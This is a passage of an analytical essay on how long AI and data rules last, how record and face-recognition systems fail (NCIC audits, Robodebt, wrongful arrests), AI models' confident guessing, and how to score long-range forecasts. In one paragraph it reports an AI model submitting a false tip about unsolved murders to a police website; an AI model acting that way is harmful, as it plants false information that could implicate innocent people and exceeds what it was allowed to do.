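The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the press release. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, but kept some of its provisions. It also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the rule covers facilities far smaller than those developers use to train their best models. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes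 the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive.

Industry's victory in May 2025 has therefore partly lasted. Companies escaped the original worldwide system, and nobody has restored the control on model weights. But they now face a restriction on remote access that the Diffusion Rule's opponents probably had not expected in exchange. The new rule is open to comment until January 2027 and may also change.

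According to Morrison Foerster, the clear long-term trend since October 2022 is that the government has expanded its controls on China's access to computing power, "albeit in fits and starts". The January 2026 loosening is a substantial exception, but the general policy has outlasted a change of president and at least one of the main rules meant to carry it out. A forecaster who followed the dispute behind the Diffusion Rule, and not only the rule and its repeal, would have expected more controls.

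### The EU's high-risk deadlines

The EU's AI Act took effect in stages after August 2024. Its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The most demanding requirements were for high-risk systems. They were due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses, such as helping employers choose staff, and in August 2027 for systems that control the safety of a product.

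Companies were supposed to be able to use technical standards to show that they complied. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025. Many countries were also late in setting up authorities to supervise the rules.

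On 8 July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The change came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites missing standards and authorities as reasons for the delay. It also narrows the definition of a safety component and replaces a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning.

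The same law strengthened other parts of the Act, so it isn't fair to call it a repeal or even a general retreat. It gave the EU's AI Office more responsibility for supervising systems built on general-purpose models. It also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. The law firm Steptoe stressed that lawmakers had not suspended any duty that already applied.

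The delay still matters, because the rules protect nobody until they apply. By the end of 2028, the requirements for listed uses will have been in force for 13 months instead of the 29 originally planned. Another delay is also possible. The standards bodies had published only one of the missing standards by October 2026, about fourteen months before the requirements apply. If the rest are late, companies will be able to make the same reasonable argument again.

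### Vetoes and state laws

SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. But it has no shutdown requirement, so the opponents of SB 1047 kept part of what they had won.

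In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill in July by 99 votes to 1, but in December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal SB 53 by itself, and a later president could revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

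### City bans on face recognition

The city bans on face recognition are older than the other rules in the table, so they give a slightly better idea of what happens over several years. San Francisco passed the first in May 2019, and other cities followed during the protests against police violence in 2020. Boston has kept its ban. New Orleans let its police use the technology again for violent crimes after about nineteen months, when murders had risen. Virginia's legislature relaxed its rule even faster. It barred local police from using face recognition without specific permission in 2021 and gave them permission, with conditions, the next year.

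A surviving ban may also cover less than it appears to. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked police elsewhere to run searches that their own cities did not allow. The bans applied only to particular departments, so police in neighbouring areas could still use the software.

### What companies promised

In July 2023 seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities before release. They intended the commitments to last only until regulations covered the same issues. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group promised to publish policies for handling severe risks, and most did.

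A company can change its published policy whenever it likes. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a more flexible policy, partly because its competitors had not made the same commitment. That reason has some merit, since one company's pause would do little good if others carried on. But Anthropic could have given the same reason in 2023, and outsiders can place little reliance on a promise that depends on what competitors do when competition gets harder.

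### Which rules lasted?

How long a rule lasts depends partly on how many people have to agree to change it. A president or a company can act alone. The EU needed the Commission, the Parliament and the member states' governments to agree, and they postponed part of the Act without abolishing it. This doesn't explain why Boston kept its ban and New Orleans did not, because a majority of the city council could have changed the ban in either city. Local crime and politics probably mattered more in those cases.

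Rules also seem to be vulnerable just before they take effect. Officials suspended the Diffusion Rule two days before most companies had to comply, and the EU changed its high-risk deadline six days before it arrived. At that point companies have not yet paid the full cost of complying, and few people depend on the protection. Once the rule applies, a company that has paid may want its competitors to pay too. Two cases are not much evidence, though, and a simpler possible explanation is that politicians put off hard decisions until a deadline forces them.

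These measures are too few and too recent to give a rate of reversal like those in the earlier survival calculation. Most are under four years old, and some have hardly begun to apply. But victories for opponents of regulation were no more secure than the rules. California passed a law a year after the veto, and new chip controls followed eighteen months after the old ones lapsed.

### Who thought these questions were settled?

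People close to these rules are less likely to assume they are settled than the word "milestone" might suggest. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), a law firm's alert, called the 2023 order "landmark", but began by saying that Trump had revoked it "as expected". Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, pointed out that Trump was keeping a campaign promise, so anyone who had treated the order as permanent had ignored a presidential candidate's public warning.

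The clearest examples come from the chip rule. In May 2025 Nvidia described the rule as "revoked", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), but a year later GAO found that it was still the law. The Commerce Department had encouraged Nvidia's reading with a press release that described the rule's requirements in the past tense, although the department later told GAO that it had only begun to repeal the rule. Nvidia may have meant only that it no longer expected anyone to enforce the rule, which would have been correct. But its statement was wrong about the law and would have been an even worse guide to future export controls.

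Other lawyers did expect restrictions to return. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* said that the concerns behind the rule "remain as salient as ever", and suggested that new restrictions might address chip smuggling. This was a good forecast, and it required only noticing that suspending the rule had not removed the reasons for it.

In California, neither side treated the veto as final. Newsom said in his veto message that he would work with the legislature on another approach, and Wiener called the veto a "setback". The European Commission still advertises the AI Act as the ["first-ever legal framework on AI"](#), but being first is not evidence of whether its drafters expected the deadlines to hold.

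Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, wrote in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that with the postponement Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". People who want stricter rules could make the same criticism.

### The declarations of autumn 2026

Three international initiatives from November 2026 are too new to judge, and two of them are still only proposals. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Al Jazeera reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for a global framework within a year. A week later, the British Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain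 would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI.

None of the three initiatives yet has all the protections that the longest-lasting privacy rules had, such as a court to enforce them. The promise to share warnings could become the most durable part of the Paris Call if the signatories name a body to receive the warnings and publish how many each has sent, because outsiders could then see who had stopped. A promise to test "where appropriate" lets a company skip a test without breaking it. How long the other two initiatives last will depend partly on whether governments write the commitments into national law before the ministers who negotiated them leave office, and whether the countries with the leading developers join.

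## Did record and decision systems work as forecasters assumed?

People who argued over data banks and face recognition usually disagreed about whether officials should have such systems, but assumed the systems would work. The systems often didn't work well, and officials relied on them anyway.

The critics of 1966 noticed part of this. Gallagher's list of threats, as Kraus gives it, began with errors and malfunctions. The rest of the list was misuse by staff, misuse by people with remote access, and breaches of confidentiality, which are mainly worries about accurate files. Elsewhere he feared that an overzealous official could use the center to "learn the inner secrets of the individual". Yorsz quotes him in the same passage as saying that the computer "neither forgives nor forgets".

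Both fears can be justified, since a computer that keeps records permanently will also keep the errors in them. But they lead people to watch for different things. Someone who expects an all-knowing state will ask how much it collects, and may never ask how often the records are wrong or what happens to the people they are wrong about.

### Kenneth Laudon's audit

While Congress was resisting the economists' center, the FBI built its own national data bank. The National Crime Information Center (NCIC) opened in January 1967, six months after Gallagher's hearings, with about 23,000 records of wanted people and stolen property. By October 1981 it held 9.3 million records, including criminal histories, and about 64,000 agencies could use it.

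Kenneth Laudon, an information systems researcher, audited these records for the Office of Technology Assessment, which published the results in 1982. He discussed them again in *Data Quality and Due Process in Large Interorganizational Record Systems* (1986). The researchers took 400 criminal histories that the FBI's Identification Division was about to mail in the summer of 1979, and another 400 that the NCIC had recently sent to users. For one recent arrest in each, they asked the local prosecutor what had happened in the case. Prosecutors responded for roughly 60% of the arrests, and the researchers could fully check about 40%.

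| Result | Identification Division | NCIC criminal histories |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests checked | 168 | 165 |
| Complete, accurate and unambiguous | 43 (26%) | 74 (45%) |
| Court outcome missing | 68 (40%) | 48 (29%) |
| Otherwise incomplete | 12 (7%) | 7 (4%) |
| Inaccurate | 34 (20%) | 32 (19%) |
| Ambiguous | 11 (7%) | 4 (2%) |

The count behind the 26% figure was a little strict, because 19 of the 68 missing outcomes were too recent for the FBI to be sure of having them, or had no known date. Counting all 19 as good records would raise the share only to 37%. The audit left out arrests for which nobody could find a court record. Police had dropped many of these cases without telling the FBI, so the true number of missing outcomes was probably higher.

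The researchers also drew 405 warrants at random from the 127,500 on the NCIC's list of wanted people, and got answers about 394. Local authorities had already cleared or withdrawn 23 of them, or 5.8%, one as long ago as 1971. This suggests that about 7,400 warrants on the list were out of date, any of which could have led to a wrongful arrest. The computer scientist Michael McFarland, in an article for Santa Clara University, gives Laudon's figure as over 15%. That seems to include 20 warrants that had ended on an unknown date and 19 that the local agency could not find. Some of those may have been valid, so the true figure is probably between 6% and 16%.

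McFarland describes the case of Michael DuCross, whom police stopped for a traffic violation and the NCIC listed as absent without leave from the Marines. He spent five months in custody before officials established that the Marines had discharged him properly.

A missing court outcome could do harm less visibly. *Data Quality of Criminal History Records* (Belair, 1985) reports that 53% of requests to the Identification Division came from outside the criminal justice system, largely for jobs, licences and security clearances. An employer who saw an arrest for theft but not the acquittal might hire someone else, and the applicant might never learn why.

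Police and prosecutors replied that they knew the records were incomplete and used them as pointers to better information. That defence is fair when a detective then telephones the court. An expert at a conference Belair describes said more bluntly that the officer on the street "doesn't care about dispositions", meaning court outcomes. However, a rejected job applicant has good reason to care whether the record includes those outcomes.

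Computers probably reduced these errors. In 1982, states with computerised systems received about 71% of court outcomes, compared with 56% in states that kept records by hand. But automation could also create gaps. Illinois's system could not accept outcomes that arrived out of sequence, which was one reason nearly 59% of the 1.24 million arrests in its files had no recorded outcome in 1983. More than thirty years after Laudon's audit, *Faulty FBI Background Checks for Employment*, by the workers' rights group NELP, found that over half the arrests the FBI reported in ten states still lacked an outcome.

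### When the target is rare

Even an accurate system will mostly flag the wrong people when the people it is meant to find are rare. Suppose the police screen 10 million people to find 1,000 who are planning a serious crime, and their system flags 99% of the planners and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 990 planners and 99,990 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags will be planning a crime. Matches between online accounts were also doubtful when few of the people sought were in the pool being searched, for the same reason.

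Catching more of the targets hardly helps. If the test caught all 1,000, about 99% of the flags would still be wrong. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number of false flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 50% |

A second test that was equally good and made its mistakes independently of the first would help as much as a hundredfold cut in false alarms. It would leave about 980 planners and 1,000 innocent people flagged. But a detective who reads every file knowing that the computer has flagged the person may repeat the computer's mistakes.

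The same arithmetic explains SAVE's wrong flags. When the thing a system is meant to detect is common, a higher share of its flags will be right, but the number of errors can still be large. eWeek's *Which Is Scarier* discusses a projection that checking 6.9 million people for criminal records by name would produce 346,000 false positives, or about one for every twenty people checked.

### Robodebt

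An Australian government scheme produced false debts even from correct income records. From 2015, the Department of Human Services looked for benefit overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year by comparing the earnings recipients had reported with tax office data. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax data gave annual income, so the department often spread the total evenly over the year.

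This method, called income averaging, assumes that people earn the same amount all year. A researcher who wrote a study for the later public inquiry explained in The Conversation that this is unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, especially students.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then earns nothing for the other half and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system will calculate that she should have received only A$50 a fortnight. Over the 13 fortnights she received the benefit, this produces a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

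The scheme, known as Robodebt, claimed A$1.7 billion from 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to China Daily (2025). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that it continued until 2019 despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. Mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The New Daily (2023) reported evidence that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019.

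Catherine Holmes, who led the Robodebt inquiry, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. Officials had given the computers the wrong calculation, so the scheme could produce false debts even when the computers did the division correctly, and better software would not have prevented them.

Compensating people has taken far longer than sending them the notices did. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, which SBS reported would go to about 125,000 registered claimants, or A$3,800 each on average. Services Australia says in *New robodebt class action settlement* that people who want an individual assessment should not expect payments to begin until mid-2028, nine years after the 2019 ruling.

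### Face recognition

Face-recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and ranks stored photographs by how similar their numbers are to that list. It can rank a photograph first even if the person the police want is not in the collection, so a search result is not an identification.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that year that police had searched with a blurred image of the shoplifter, and the software had returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of six photographs. The contractor's choice was not an independent check, because the software had already found a man who resembled the one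 in the video. Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that officers would not arrest anyone on a face-recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one.

By January 2025, The Washington Post had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after face-recognition matches. In many of these cases, officers had skipped basic checks such as looking into an alibi. The error rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many searches the police have run. Police often don't tell defendants that they used the software, so there are probably other cases.

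Face recognition can work well despite these arrests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, reported that the best software failed in 4% of searches in 2014 and only 0.2% in 2018. But its tests used mostly good photographs of people who were in the collection being searched. Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said in 2020 that relying on the software alone would misidentify someone 95 to 97% of the time. This was a rough estimate, but it was for the kind of images his officers had. Forecasters who relied only on the laboratory result would have expected far too much of the software in Detroit, though they might have missed how quickly it was improving if they had used only Craig's estimate.

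### Does AI work?

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued that debates about AI policy too often assume the systems work. Companies encourage this belief, but critics can reinforce it too. If a critic objects only that a hiring program is biased, the company can promise to remove the bias, and nobody asks whether the program can identify good employees at all.

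Raji and colleagues sorted failures by cause. Some systems are given an impossible task, such as judging a person's criminality from their face. Others have faults in their design or construction, or fail when people use them in new conditions. A company may also exaggerate what its product does. Robodebt was a design failure, although it didn't need AI. Williams's arrest resulted partly from running a search on an image too poor for it.

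Their argument is useful to regulators because people may never agree how much privacy to give up for security. If a system provides no security, a regulator can reject it without settling that question, just as it could reject a faulty car. The argument is weaker for systems that work some of the time, as most AI models now do.

By late 2026 many models could do difficult work but still gave wrong answers confidently. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured how often models guessed on questions they could not answer correctly. In November it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. In October the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

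A rate of 59% means that the model guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer, not that 59% of its answers are wrong. If it knows the answers to 80 questions out of 100, it will give about 12 wrong answers and admit ignorance 8 times. Someone checking its work would have to find the 12 errors among 92 equally confident answers. Leading models differ in how often they guess, and some seldom do, which suggests that frequent guessing is avoidable.

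AI can also put false information into other people's records. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune. The site marked the tip as spam, and there is no sign that it led police to suspect anyone. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable. The errors Laudon described came mostly from police and courts that failed to update their own files, whereas a model with internet access can add errors from outside many times before anybody notices.

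Assuming that AI will keep failing would be just as serious a mistake. Its abilities are improving very quickly, and an open-weight model can already break into recent versions of Firefox on its own. In the screening example, a tenfold fall in false alarms would raise the share of correct flags from 1% to 9%, and a hundredfold fall would raise it to 50%. Such improvements would greatly weaken the objection that mass screening doesn't work. Forecasters should therefore forecast an AI system's accuracy separately from its effects, and revise that forecast often.

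### Orwell and Kafka

In *Privacy and Power* (2001), the law professor Daniel Solove argued that most discussions of what people fear from collections of personal data borrowed their picture from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which Big Brother watches people in order to control them. Solove thought Franz Kafka's *The Trial* often fitted better. Officials arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, and a court he doesn't understand decides his case using records he can't see. He suffers because he has no part in the process, whether or not anyone is watching him.

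In Orwell's picture, the government has a purpose and knows a great deal. Kafka's officials may be careless, and none of them needs to wish Josef K. harm. Solove thought Orwell's picture, though not always wrong, led people to look for secret watching and deliberate oppression. They could then overlook an ordinary office that made decisions about people from files those people could not see or correct.

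Vance Packard came close to this idea in 1966, when he told Gallagher's subcommittee that an American Big Brother might be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency" rather than someone greedy for power. Packard saw that oppression didn't have to be intended, but he still assumed the bureaucrat would be competent. The officials who kept DuCross in custody for five months were much more like Kafka's bureaucrats.

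Whether people compare record systems to Big Brother or to the court in Kafka's *The Trial* affects which protections they ask for. People who fear Big Brother naturally ask for limits on data collection. Someone in Josef K.'s position also needs to know what the file contains, correct it, and hold an official accountable for the decision. The Privacy Act of 1974 gave people some of these rights against federal agencies, so legislators had considered more than secret surveillance.

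### Does error limit power?

If a government's systems are often wrong, it may have less control than forecasters feared. False alarms waste investigators' time and hide the real targets. Errors also weaken the incentive to obey. Suppose a government punishes 99% of dissidents and 1% of everyone else. A dissident who stops dissenting cuts the risk of punishment by 98 percentage points. If the government instead punishes 50% of dissidents and 40% of everyone else, stopping cuts the risk by only 10 points, and the dissident may decide to carry on.

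This does limit control, but it is little comfort to the 40%, because it makes power more arbitrary without reducing it. Orwell's citizens could at least try to stay out of trouble by obeying, but obedience gives much less protection when punishment is nearly random.

A government that doesn't mind hurting innocent people can also make good use of a poor system. In the screening example, police who detained everyone the test flagged would lock up 990 of the 1,000 people they wanted, along with 99,990 others. A democracy with independent courts could hardly do this, but a dictator might consider it a great success to narrow the search from 10 million people to about 101,000.

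Officials can even benefit from a mistake. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), police in Phoenix arrested Isaac Evans because their computer showed a warrant that a court had cancelled 17 days earlier. They found marijuana in his car, and the Supreme Court let prosecutors use it as evidence. The Court reasoned that court staff had probably made the error and that excluding the evidence would not make them more careful. Security Boulevard's *Garbage In, Gospel Out* (2020) quotes the dissenting view that computerisation "greatly amplifies an error's effect" because many agencies share the same database.

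Shared records are also hard to correct. In McFarland's account, police arrested a man because a criminal had stolen his wallet and used his name. After the authorities cleared him, police arrested him five more times in 14 months. A local letter confirming his innocence did not prevent further trouble in other states, and he needed a long court battle to remove the record everywhere.

People may also obey a system because they wrongly believe it is accurate. An insurer charged Charles Zimmerman 25% too much for medical cover because a shared database wrongly listed him as an alcoholic. The insurer was supposed to investigate for itself but had accepted the entry. Some of Robodebt's victims may have paid for the same reason. Of the people it accused, 88% paid something, although the government had no lawful basis for these demands. We can't tell how many believed they owed the money, since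 others may have paid out of fear or had the money taken from their tax refunds.

Errors in records affect some people more than others. A 2004 Federal Reserve study found many mistakes in credit records but only a modest effect on most people's credit scores. The effect was larger for people with low scores or short credit histories, who are also likely to find it harder to pay a lawyer or wait months for a correction.

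The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people a clear way to challenge automated decisions and publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit such systems. These measures could have helped the student with the false debt. They would do much less for a dissident the police had correctly identified, because the file would contain no errors to correct.

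## When is a failed forecast wrong, and when is it only early?

A system that makes too many mistakes in one decade may work well in the next, so a forecast can miss its date and still come true. In October 1964 Gilbert Burck wrote in *Fortune* that "in twenty years or so" computers would doubtless mass-produce pop tunes more cheaply than professional songwriters. This had not happened by 1984. Jeremy Kahn (2024), in *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*, judged that the date was off by at least a factor of three, but by 2024 artists and advertisers were worrying about software that could do much of what Burck had described. Someone checking the forecast in 1984 would have called it wrong, but today it would more likely be called early.

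Anybody whose forecast has failed can use the same excuse, though, and it is often a bad one.

### Scoring the parts separately

A forecast about technology and power usually makes several claims at once, and some can be right when others are wrong. It helps to score six parts separately:

- the mechanism, or what is supposed to cause the change
- the actor who is supposed to gain or use the power
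- the form, such as one central file or many linked ones
- the scale, or how many people and organisations the change affects
- the date
- the conditions, or what the forecaster said had to happen first

Mistakes about the mechanism, actor or form are framing errors. Burck got the form roughly right but the date badly wrong. Whether he got the mechanism right is debatable, because he extrapolated from 1960s programs that composed short pieces of music, while today's systems learn from huge collections of recordings.

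We can then give the forecast as a whole one of four verdicts. It is wrong if its mechanism would not produce the result however long we waited, and premature if the mechanism does produce the result, but late. It is averted if the result would have happened but somebody prevented it. It is untestable if no evidence could show whether it came true. Forecasting researchers check for this with the clairvoyance test, which a question fails if someone who could see the whole future would still have to ask what it means, as with "Will computers threaten freedom?"

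We can safely call a failed forecast premature only after the event has happened. Before then, calling it premature predicts that the event will still happen, and that prediction needs its own date and evidence.

### "Off on timing" and "almost right"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Many experts whose forecasts failed did not accept that they had misunderstood anything. Some said only their timing was off, and others said they had been almost right, because a small change in events would have produced the result they expected.

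Either defence can be true. In 1995, 49.4% of voters in Quebec supported sovereignty, so a forecast that Quebec would vote to leave Canada was almost right. But Tetlock found that experts used these arguments mainly to explain failures. Those whose forecasts came true seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong. Experts also changed their minds less after a failure than their own earlier statements implied they should. Tetlock explains in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that they had been too confident to begin with. When they were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

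A fairer way to give credit for near misses is to rescore everybody's forecasts as if a particular near miss had happened. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) did this in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists had done better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons. Their advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. An expert who claims credit for the first near miss should therefore accept the penalty for the second.

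A forecaster who says a forecast was only "off on timing" should be willing to give a new date and be judged by it. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Luu (2022) points out in *futurist predictions* that Ehrlich later changed the period to the "1970s and 1980s". The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that within ten years people's remaining life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. The predicted wait had grown from ten years to thirteen, which is a bad sign, because it should get shorter if the mechanism is working.

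### What forty empty years can tell us

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast given as a probability. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that something will happen by 1985, and it does not. The forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.7² = 0.49. If the forecaster had written 2025 instead, and the event had happened by then, the score would be 0.3² = 0.09. A 50% guess would score 0.25 either way, so the first forecast does much worse than guessing and the second much better, though the forecaster's understanding of the mechanism could be the same in both. The bad score is fair, since anyone who spent money preparing for 1985 wasted it, but it does not show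 whether the forecaster was wrong about the mechanism or only about the date.

Asking a forecaster for probabilities by several dates gives more information than asking for one. Suppose the event happens in 2015. A forecaster who had said 20% by 1985, 45% by 2005 and 70% by 2025 would have an average Brier score of 0.11, where lower is better. One who had said 70% for all three dates would average 0.36.

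A different calculation applies when the event still has not happened. Suppose we think at first that a forecast is equally likely to be premature or wrong. If it is premature, the event has the same chance of happening every year, with an even chance of happening within 20 years. If it is wrong, the event will never happen. The chance that a premature forecast would still be unfulfilled after 40 years is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, while a wrong one is certain to be unfulfilled. The probability that the forecast is only premature is therefore:

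(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1) = 20%

The probability that the forecast is right would have been 33% after 20 years without the predicted outcome, and it falls to 11% after 60. Each decade without that outcome is therefore evidence against the forecast, but even 60 such years would not refute it.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the even chance comes at 80 years instead of 20, the probability after 40 years is still 41%. It is also 41% with the original 20 years if the mechanism needed some technology that did not exist for the first 30, because only the last ten years count as a test of the forecast. A defender can therefore rescue almost any forecast by assuming a longer wait or a missing condition after the fact. This defence is much more convincing if the forecaster named the condition in advance.

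People also find it hard to turn a yearly chance into a date. An even chance over 20 years is about 3.4% a year. Someone who adds up the yearly chances would expect the event to be certain within 30 years, when the true chance is about 65%, and so might predict too early a date while being right about everything else. Tetlock and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake, averaging the yearly chances. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, someone who averaged would put the risk over a century at 1%, when it would be about 63%.

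### Four old forecasts

The table applies this method to Leavitt and Whisler's forecast about head offices, Greenberger's computer utility, the single dossier Westin pictured for 1975, and the fear that computers would end practical anonymity. A person has practical anonymity when finding out who they are, or what they have done, would take more money or effort than anyone is willing to spend. Anthony Prisendorf defended something like this in 1966 when he called bureaucracy perhaps privacy's best protection.

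| Part | Head-office control | Computer utility | Single federal dossier | Loss of practical anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Right in some firms | Mostly right | Partly right: agencies did combine records | Right: searching and matching became cheap |
| Actor | Right where top managers already dominated | Nearly right: a few giant firms | Right: the government | Too narrow: companies and individuals can search too |
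| Form | Mostly wrong | Partly right: people have their own computers as well | Wrong so far: agencies link separate files | Partly right: links matter more than one store |
| Scale | Wrong: most middle managers stayed | Right in the end | Wrong so far | Depends on how much a person has put on record |
| Date | 1980s: about right for the cuts that did happen | 2000: perhaps 15 years early | 1975: wrong | None |
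| Conditions | Head office delegates only what it cannot handle: often false | No "unforeseen obstacles": too vague | None stated | None stated |
| Verdict | Wrong as a general forecast | Premature | Wrong about form, possibly averted | Premature, partly untestable |

Greenberger thought a computer utility, an interactive computing service, might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964. According to the Census Bureau, about 78% of American homes had a telephone in 1960, but only about 42% of households had internet access in 2000. Internet access reached about 78% in the mid-2010s. By then cloud computing was a large industry led by a handful of companies, rather than the one or two Greenberger had expected. He had also suggested that big users of computers might become suppliers, as Amazon did when it began renting out computing power in 2006.

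"Premature" seems the best verdict on Greenberger's forecast, even by a strict standard, because the heavy shared cost of machines and software, on which he based his argument, is a large part of why the cloud companies are so big. A strict judge could still refuse to call cloud computing a fulfilment of the forecast, because Greenberger did not foresee that households would buy hundreds of millions of their own computers in the meantime, or that people would reach the utility through a powerful computer in their pocket. But he used a looser standard himself. He called Vannevar Bush's 1945 forecasts about computers "a virtual bull's-eye" in a functional sense, although Bush had not counted on transistors or stored programs. By that standard, cloud computing fulfils Greenberger's forecast.

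About forty years have passed since the date Leavitt and Whisler forecast, so the calculation above would give a 20% chance that they were also only early. Better evidence than the time elapsed comes from researchers who studied firms that had installed computers and found that the effect depended on who already held power. That finding counts against the mechanism itself, at least as a general rule, and waiting longer would not change it.

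Judges could also disagree about whether the forecast about anonymity has come true. Lermen and colleagues' method for naming forum users would have astonished people in 1966, but the users it named had once linked to their own professional profiles. A judge who requires the method to work on an ordinary person who has posted very little would say the forecast has not come true yet. Nobody in the 1960s set a threshold that could settle the disagreement.

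### Warnings that change the outcome

A forecast can also fail because people believed it, which is now called a self-defeating prophecy. The sociologist Robert Merton gave an example in a 1936 paper. Karl Marx had predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised unions partly in response, and the unions slowed the process Marx had described.

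The single federal dossier may be another example, since officials shelved the National Data Center after critics warned about it. To show that the critics averted a dossier, we would have to show that the center would otherwise have become one and that nothing else would have stopped it. The economists had planned only a statistical center, and the project might have ended even without the critics.

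The problem remains even if warnings are very effective. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a dossier if nobody objects, and warnings cut this to 10%. In 70 cases out of 100 there would have been no dossier anyway, in 20 the warnings prevent it, and in 10 it happens despite them. If no dossier appears, the chance that the warnings prevented it is 20 in 90, or 22%. The warnings would still have been well worth making, since they removed two thirds of the risk, but most people who later claimed to have stopped the dossier would be wrong.

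A similar project offers weak evidence that the economists' center would not have become a complete file on every American. Congress did not stop the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which grew enormously without becoming such a file. The evidence is weak because police and tax records have different uses, and because the FBI's officials had heard the same warnings.

### Scoring long-range forecasts

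Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for studies of how often long-range forecasters had been right, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method to compare them with, so nobody could tell whether their forecasts were hard or easy. Many forecasts were also too vague to score. His first example is a 1964 forecast of "a central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, the forecast came true decades earlier than if it means billions.

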